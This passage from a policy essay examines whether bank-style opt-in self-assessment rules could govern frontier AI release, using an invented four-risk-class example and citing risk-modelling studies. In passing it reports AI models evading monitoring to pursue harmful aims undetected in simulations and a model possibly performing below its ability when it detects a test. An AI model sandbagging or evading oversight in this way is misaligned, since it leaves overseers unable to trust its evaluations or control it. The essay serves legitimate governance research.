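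The high self-ratings are harder to apply to a permission scheme. In a voluntary framework, a developer that reports a serious risk decides for itself what to do next. Under a permission scheme, the regulator would set the consequences, and the developer could avoid them by keeping the default for that class of risk. Suppose the default for cyber misuse is a 40-day wait before release, and a developer's private tests suggest that an honest self-assessment would mean 90 days. If the developer can choose which risks to self-assess, it keeps the default and releases 50 days earlier without understating anything. OpenAI had no such option with Astra because its framework had no default. It could rate the model honestly or understate the risk, and outside testers would probably have noticed an understatement.

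Developers have also made their voluntary assessments so far without the incentive that an opt-in scheme would give them. No developer has yet been able to shorten a compulsory wait or drop a compulsory safeguard by showing that its model was safe, so there is no evidence about which risks companies would volunteer to assess in return for those benefits.

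## Whether the banking rules would work for AI developers

No regulator has applied the banking rules to an AI developer, so the example here is invented. Suppose a developer has finished a new model, and its regulator recognises four classes of risk. Each class has a default wait before release, which a permitted self-assessment can shorten or lengthen. The table assumes the assessment is honest and correct. The numbers are made up, and the conclusions drawn from them are inferences from the developer's incentives, not findings.

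| Risk class | Default wait | Wait under an honest self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 30 days | 60 days |
| Cyber misuse | 40 days | 20 days |
| Loss of control | 10 days | 45 days |
| Harmful manipulation | None | 15 days |

Bank capital adds up across portfolios, but these waits run at the same time, so the longest one sets the release date. The developer releases after 40 days if it follows every default and after 60 if it assesses every risk. If it can choose, it assesses only cyber misuse, which leaves the 30-day default for weapons as the longest wait. It then releases the model 10 days earlier than under the defaults and 30 days earlier than a full assessment would allow. The cyber default was longer than cyber misuse required, but the extra days also gave testers time to find other dangers, much as a bank's surplus capital on home loans could cover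 losses elsewhere.

| Rule | What the developer does | Release after |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults only | Follows all four defaults | 40 days |
| Choice by class | Assesses cyber misuse | 30 days |
| Full use | Stays on the defaults, because assessing everything would mean 60 days | 40 days |
| British tests, if it can model all four risks | Stays on the defaults, for the same reason | 40 days |
| British tests, if it can model only cyber misuse | Assesses cyber misuse | 30 days |
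| Power to compel, used for weapons | Assesses weapons | 60 days |

Full use keeps the wait at 40 days because it discourages the developer from applying, so the regulator learns nothing about any of the four risks. The two British rows differ only in which risks the developer can model. Three of the defaults are far below 95 per cent of the honest figure, so the developer would have to assess those classes if it could. Compulsion works here only because the regulator picked the right class and someone was able to assess it.

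### Days, tests and safeguards

The example is easy because it compares only days. Suppose instead that the cyber self-assessment allows release after 20 days but limits sales to vetted customers for three months. Someone has to decide whether that is lighter than a 40-day wait followed by unrestricted sales, and the British 95 per cent test provides no way to compare the two.

One substitute is cost to the developer, but the cost of one default depends on the others, so a class-by-class comparison will misstate it. Suppose each day of delay costs $2 million. The 40-day cyber default seems to cost $80 million, but halving it to 20 days saves only $20 million, because the weapons default still holds the model back until day 30. If the weapons default were 60 days, halving the cyber default would save nothing.

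Cost also measures the burden on the developer rather than how well everyone else is protected. For a bank the two are closely tied, since each pound of capital costs the shareholders something and can absorb a pound of losses. But an AI developer can spend a lot of money on a safeguard that does not work. Cost is therefore a good predictor of which classes a developer will choose, but it does not reliably show how much danger remains after that choice.

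Expected harm would measure protection directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. It estimates that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to cyber losses if anyone could use it through a public interface. To reduce that to $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 per cent of the public level. In principle, a regulator could use such figures to compare a vetting scheme with a technical safeguard.

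The inputs are very rough. The estimate scales with the world's existing cyber losses, which Anterola and colleagues put at $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range alone puts the added harm between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The researchers assumed how much each release restriction helps. They also left out AI's help to defenders, although most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, where defenders may benefit most. The calculation supports the conclusion that the added harm from public release would exceed $1 billion, but it is too imprecise for a test with a 5 per cent tolerance. Audits of how often vetting, monitoring and refusals fail would replace the weakest assumptions with measurements.

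Comparing the risks from weapons and cyberattacks also requires a way to convert between deaths and dollars. Anterola and colleagues use the threshold in California's SB 53, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion. Treating those two figures as equivalent implies $20 million per casualty, but legislators never said they intended that conversion. The threshold also applies to single incidents, whereas the cyber estimate is the total for a year of mostly small ones.

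Ranking risks is less demanding than measuring them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes how the UK's National Risk Register places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks in broad categories of likelihood and impact. An AI regulator could define a few bands in each risk class and attach fixed duties to each band, as bank supervisors do for specialised loans that a bank cannot model. A developer could then keep the default for a risk class only if an assessment would not put its model in a higher band than the default assumes.

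Ranking models in bands hides how large a shortfall is and gives developers a reason to aim just below a boundary. But it compares models only within one class, so it needs no way to convert between classes. Ranking therefore looks like the better substitute. A regulator could test it cheaply by asking several independent teams to sort the same dozen models into bands. If the teams often disagreed, the bands would be no better than the dollar figures.

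### What researchers can measure now

Only cyber misuse has estimates in units of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack and expressed the results as expected annual losses in dollars. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected loss. For one ransomware scenario, human experts and AI-simulated experts both estimated how much AI would add, and the humans' estimates were higher, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

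Cyber risk also has tests that outsiders can repeat. In one, a model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 3 to 56 per cent, according to Anterola and colleagues. For this class of risk, a regulator can get a more precise estimate by having the test run more times.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. They decline to give an overall figure. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is no observed data on their frequency, success rate or harm to check an estimate against. AI now helps a great deal with information, but its effect on the later stages, which depend on physical work and practical skill, is much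 less certain.

Trials with people measure part of this. Anterola and colleagues report that experts' plans scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under Anthropic's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, the results had no confidence intervals, and a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Because of the sample size and an outlier, the report concludes only that neither model tested gave novices material help.

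A developer can also affect the result through its choice of baseline. The Beam trial used another company's model, Kimi K3, whereas OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021. A model that looks harmless compared with Kimi K3 could look dangerous compared with the 2021 tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing results from different kinds of study and recommends reporting them separately for each type of user. If several laboratories used the same baseline, set by the regulator, their results would show whether trials can at least rank models.

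There is a promising way to rank models by their risk of loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 models for misaligned motives, dangerous abilities and skill at evading monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. It compares the product with how often each model pursued a harmful aim undetected in 400 simulated cases. The correlation was 0.84 across models, but 0.57 at the level of individual scenarios. The score could help sort models into bands, but it cannot show that the safest model is safe enough, because nobody knows how failures in a simulation translate into harm outside it.

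Anterola and colleagues consider a harm model infeasible for the related danger that AI will speed up its own development. They propose a trigger based on pace instead, which would apply when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. This requires no estimate of harm, but a regulator would learn of the breach only after months of acceleration.

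Researchers can test AI manipulation on real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. A Gemini model changed people's beliefs and behaviour on policy, finance and health. The effects differed by subject and country, and the model was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative tactics more often. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so their results cover only much milder effects.

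That finding weakens benchmarks such as *CogManip* (2026), which scores how manipulatively models behave. Measures of success can also disagree. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Qwen3-Max persuaded its targets 95.5 per cent of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.8 did so 82.2 per cent of the time, but Qwen3-Max moved opinions less on average. A regulator's ranking of the two would therefore depend on which measure it used. Evidence from actual use might help, and CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the EU's AI Office discussed in July 2026 using it alongside pre-release tests.

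Touzet and colleagues call AI risk modelling "still in its infancy" and point out that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. By that standard, a developer could defend a rough self-assessment of cyber misuse today but would be guessing at the size of the other three risks.

### The exemption for risks nobody can model

The British exemption for classes that a bank cannot reasonably model would therefore cover three of the developer's four classes. The exemption often applies to loans that rarely default, but for AI it would cover weapons and loss of control, which may be the most serious dangers.

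A developer also has more control than a bank over whether it learns to assess a risk. A bank accumulates data as borrowers repay or default, even if it isn't studying them, but an AI developer gets trial data only if it runs trials. In the example, the developer waits 60 days if it learns to assess the weapons risk and applies for permission, but 30 days if it never learns and assesses only cyber misuse. There is no evidence that a developer has avoided research to shorten its wait.

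The EU code of practice avoids most of the problem. Under the commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a signatory must model and estimate every systemic risk it identifies, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. A recital in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* also calls for precaution where poor data prevent a complete assessment. But a signatory may skip independent outside evaluation if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Evaluators might all turn down a developer that offered them little money or access.

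A stricter rule would put a model in the highest band for any risk that its developer had not studied. The regulator would specify a minimum set of trials, and only their results could move the model to a lower band. Failing to study a risk would then delay the developer. The rule would be hard on small companies that could not afford the trials, so the regulator might have to pay for shared ones.

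Work already under way could show when developers can no longer say that a risk is too hard to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender with separate contracts for weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation, each including workshops on risk modelling. SecureBio (2026) announced that a consortium it belongs to, led by the non-profit FAR.AI, had won the weapons contract. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* adds that FAR.AI will also test models for the manipulation contract. If these contractors develop evaluations that other teams can repeat, a developer could hardly claim that it is unable to assess the same risks. If they fail, that claim becomes more believable, and the case for a strict default gets stronger.

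### Small on average, enormous when it happens

A size threshold works for banks because a small portfolio can cause only a small loss, but an AI risk with a small expected loss can still cause a very large one. Suppose the developer's cyber risk is $68 billion a year, and its model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm from the attack is $1 billion a year, about 1.5 per cent of the combined total, so biological risk counts as immaterial under a 5 per cent threshold. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the share is 13 per cent and the risk is material, but nobody can say which probability is right.

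A threshold based on the most likely loss would ignore a few possible outcomes that are much worse. In the ransomware scenario that Murray and colleagues studied, such outcomes were bad enough to push the experts' average estimate above the middle half of their range.

Severity is a better basis than size for deciding whether a class of risk is immaterial. A regulator could refuse to call a class immaterial if one plausible incident would cross the harm threshold in SB 53. The first three classes in the example would all count as material. Manipulation might not, because it can do small amounts of harm to millions of people without any single catastrophe. It would need a separate test for total harm. Independent panels could check whether a numerical limit is usable. If their estimates for a class fell on both sides of 5 per cent, the regulator should drop the limit.

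### Timetables

A bank that lacks data on car loans can say roughly when it will have five years of records. A developer cannot give a similar date for biological risk, because waiting does not produce the missing observations and the trial results so far have not brought an answer steadily closer. The developer would therefore keep extending its roll-out plan, with an honest reason each time.

The EU code offers a more useful timetable because it requires a developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. A regulator could use that date as the deadline for a sound assessment method, so that the plan's deadline depends on when the method will be needed rather than when it might be convenient. If the method was not ready by then, the developer would face the strictest default for that class until it was. The AI Office could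 find out within a few model generations whether this is practical by comparing the estimated dates with the actual ones. If models regularly arrived early, the regulator would have to set the deadline earlier than the estimate.

Limits on returning to the default would be easier to apply to AI developers. They should work reasonably well for cyber misuse, because a developer could not drop an unwelcome assessment and outsiders could check it by repeating the tests. For the other three classes of risk, a developer could stay in the scheme and still bias its assessment without anyone being able to prove it.

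### Relabelling and internal use

Banks are not allowed to lower their requirements by passing risk between companies in the same group. An AI developer could lower its requirements more easily, by assigning a capability to a different risk class. A model that breaks into networks poses a cyber risk if a criminal directs it and a loss-of-control risk if it does so without being told to. In the example, moving the finding from one class to the other would cut the default wait from 40 days to 10.

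The Basel Committee's requirement for consistent classification would catch a developer that changed labels between models, but not one that chose the convenient label from the start. Basel rules also link some neighbouring categories. For example, a bank that adopts the advanced approach for its most volatile commercial property loans should also use it for material loans on income-producing property. Cyber misuse and loss of control might need a similar link. In their score, Huang and colleagues already count cyber and weapons abilities as part of the risk of losing control.

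A simpler rule would count a dangerous capability in every class to which it could contribute. A developer would have less reason to object to this than a bank, which would have to hold capital twice for the same loan. The developer's waits would run at the same time, so only the longest would matter, though duplicate tests would still cost money. To see whether relabelling is a real problem, a regulator could give outside reviewers test results without the developer's labels and ask them to assign the classes.

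A developer can also avoid a wait before release by keeping the model for internal use. That is reasonable for cyber misuse by customers, since Anterola and colleagues found internal use to be the only option clearly below their $1 billion mark. But Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training systems and security controls, get less outside scrutiny, and may run without the usual safety filters. Keeping a model internal can therefore lower the risk of customer misuse while raising the risk of loss of control.

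Any relief for models that aren't released should depend on the class of risk. A developer that kept its model internal might avoid the waiting period for cyber risks, but would still have to meet the loss-of-control requirements before using the model widely within the company. Records of which models staff were using, and with what permissions, would show whether a rule that applied only to release was leading developers to keep risky models for internal use.

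### How strict the default is

Most of these failures start with a default that is too weak. If the regulator raised the waits for weapons, loss of control and manipulation to 60, 45 and 15 days, the developer could freely choose which risks to assess and would still release after 60 days. It would assess cyber misuse and gain nothing from leaving the rest unassessed. The regulator would not need a 95 per cent test or have to judge the developer's motives. Where there is no default, leaving a risk unassessed is always the least burdensome choice, and a regulator applying a rule on selection has little to compare that choice with.

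A case from April 2026 shows the effect of a missing threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber risk and added safeguards under its framework. Claude Mythos Preview completed the same simulated network attack three times as often, in six of ten attempts, but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. According to Anterola and colleagues, an earlier version of the policy had left the cyber threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, but a less careful company could have sold it to everyone under the same policy.

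However, a regulator who knew the right waits would have little need for self-assessment. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules, but are better placed to judge a company's practices. It recommends starting with broad principles, under close supervision, and making them more specific over time. On that view, a precise default for loss of control would be premature.

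But a default can be strict without being precise. A flat 60-day wait for the three classes that nobody can measure would be easy to write and would work in the example. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. The objection is that a safe model would have to wait too. Its developer could earn a shorter wait with good evidence in cyber misuse, but not yet in the other classes, and customers would miss any benefits the model might have provided in those weeks.

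A trial could show which default waits are too short. For a year, a regulator could require a self-assessment in all four classes alongside the default, and enforce whichever wait was longer. Developers would gain nothing during the trial by choosing their risks, and the regulator would have both figures for the same models. Developers might still understate their risks in the hope of gentler rules later. Outside testers could catch some of this in cyber misuse. In the other three classes, a self-assessment longer than the default would be strong evidence that the default was too short, but a shorter one would prove little because the developer might have understated the risk.
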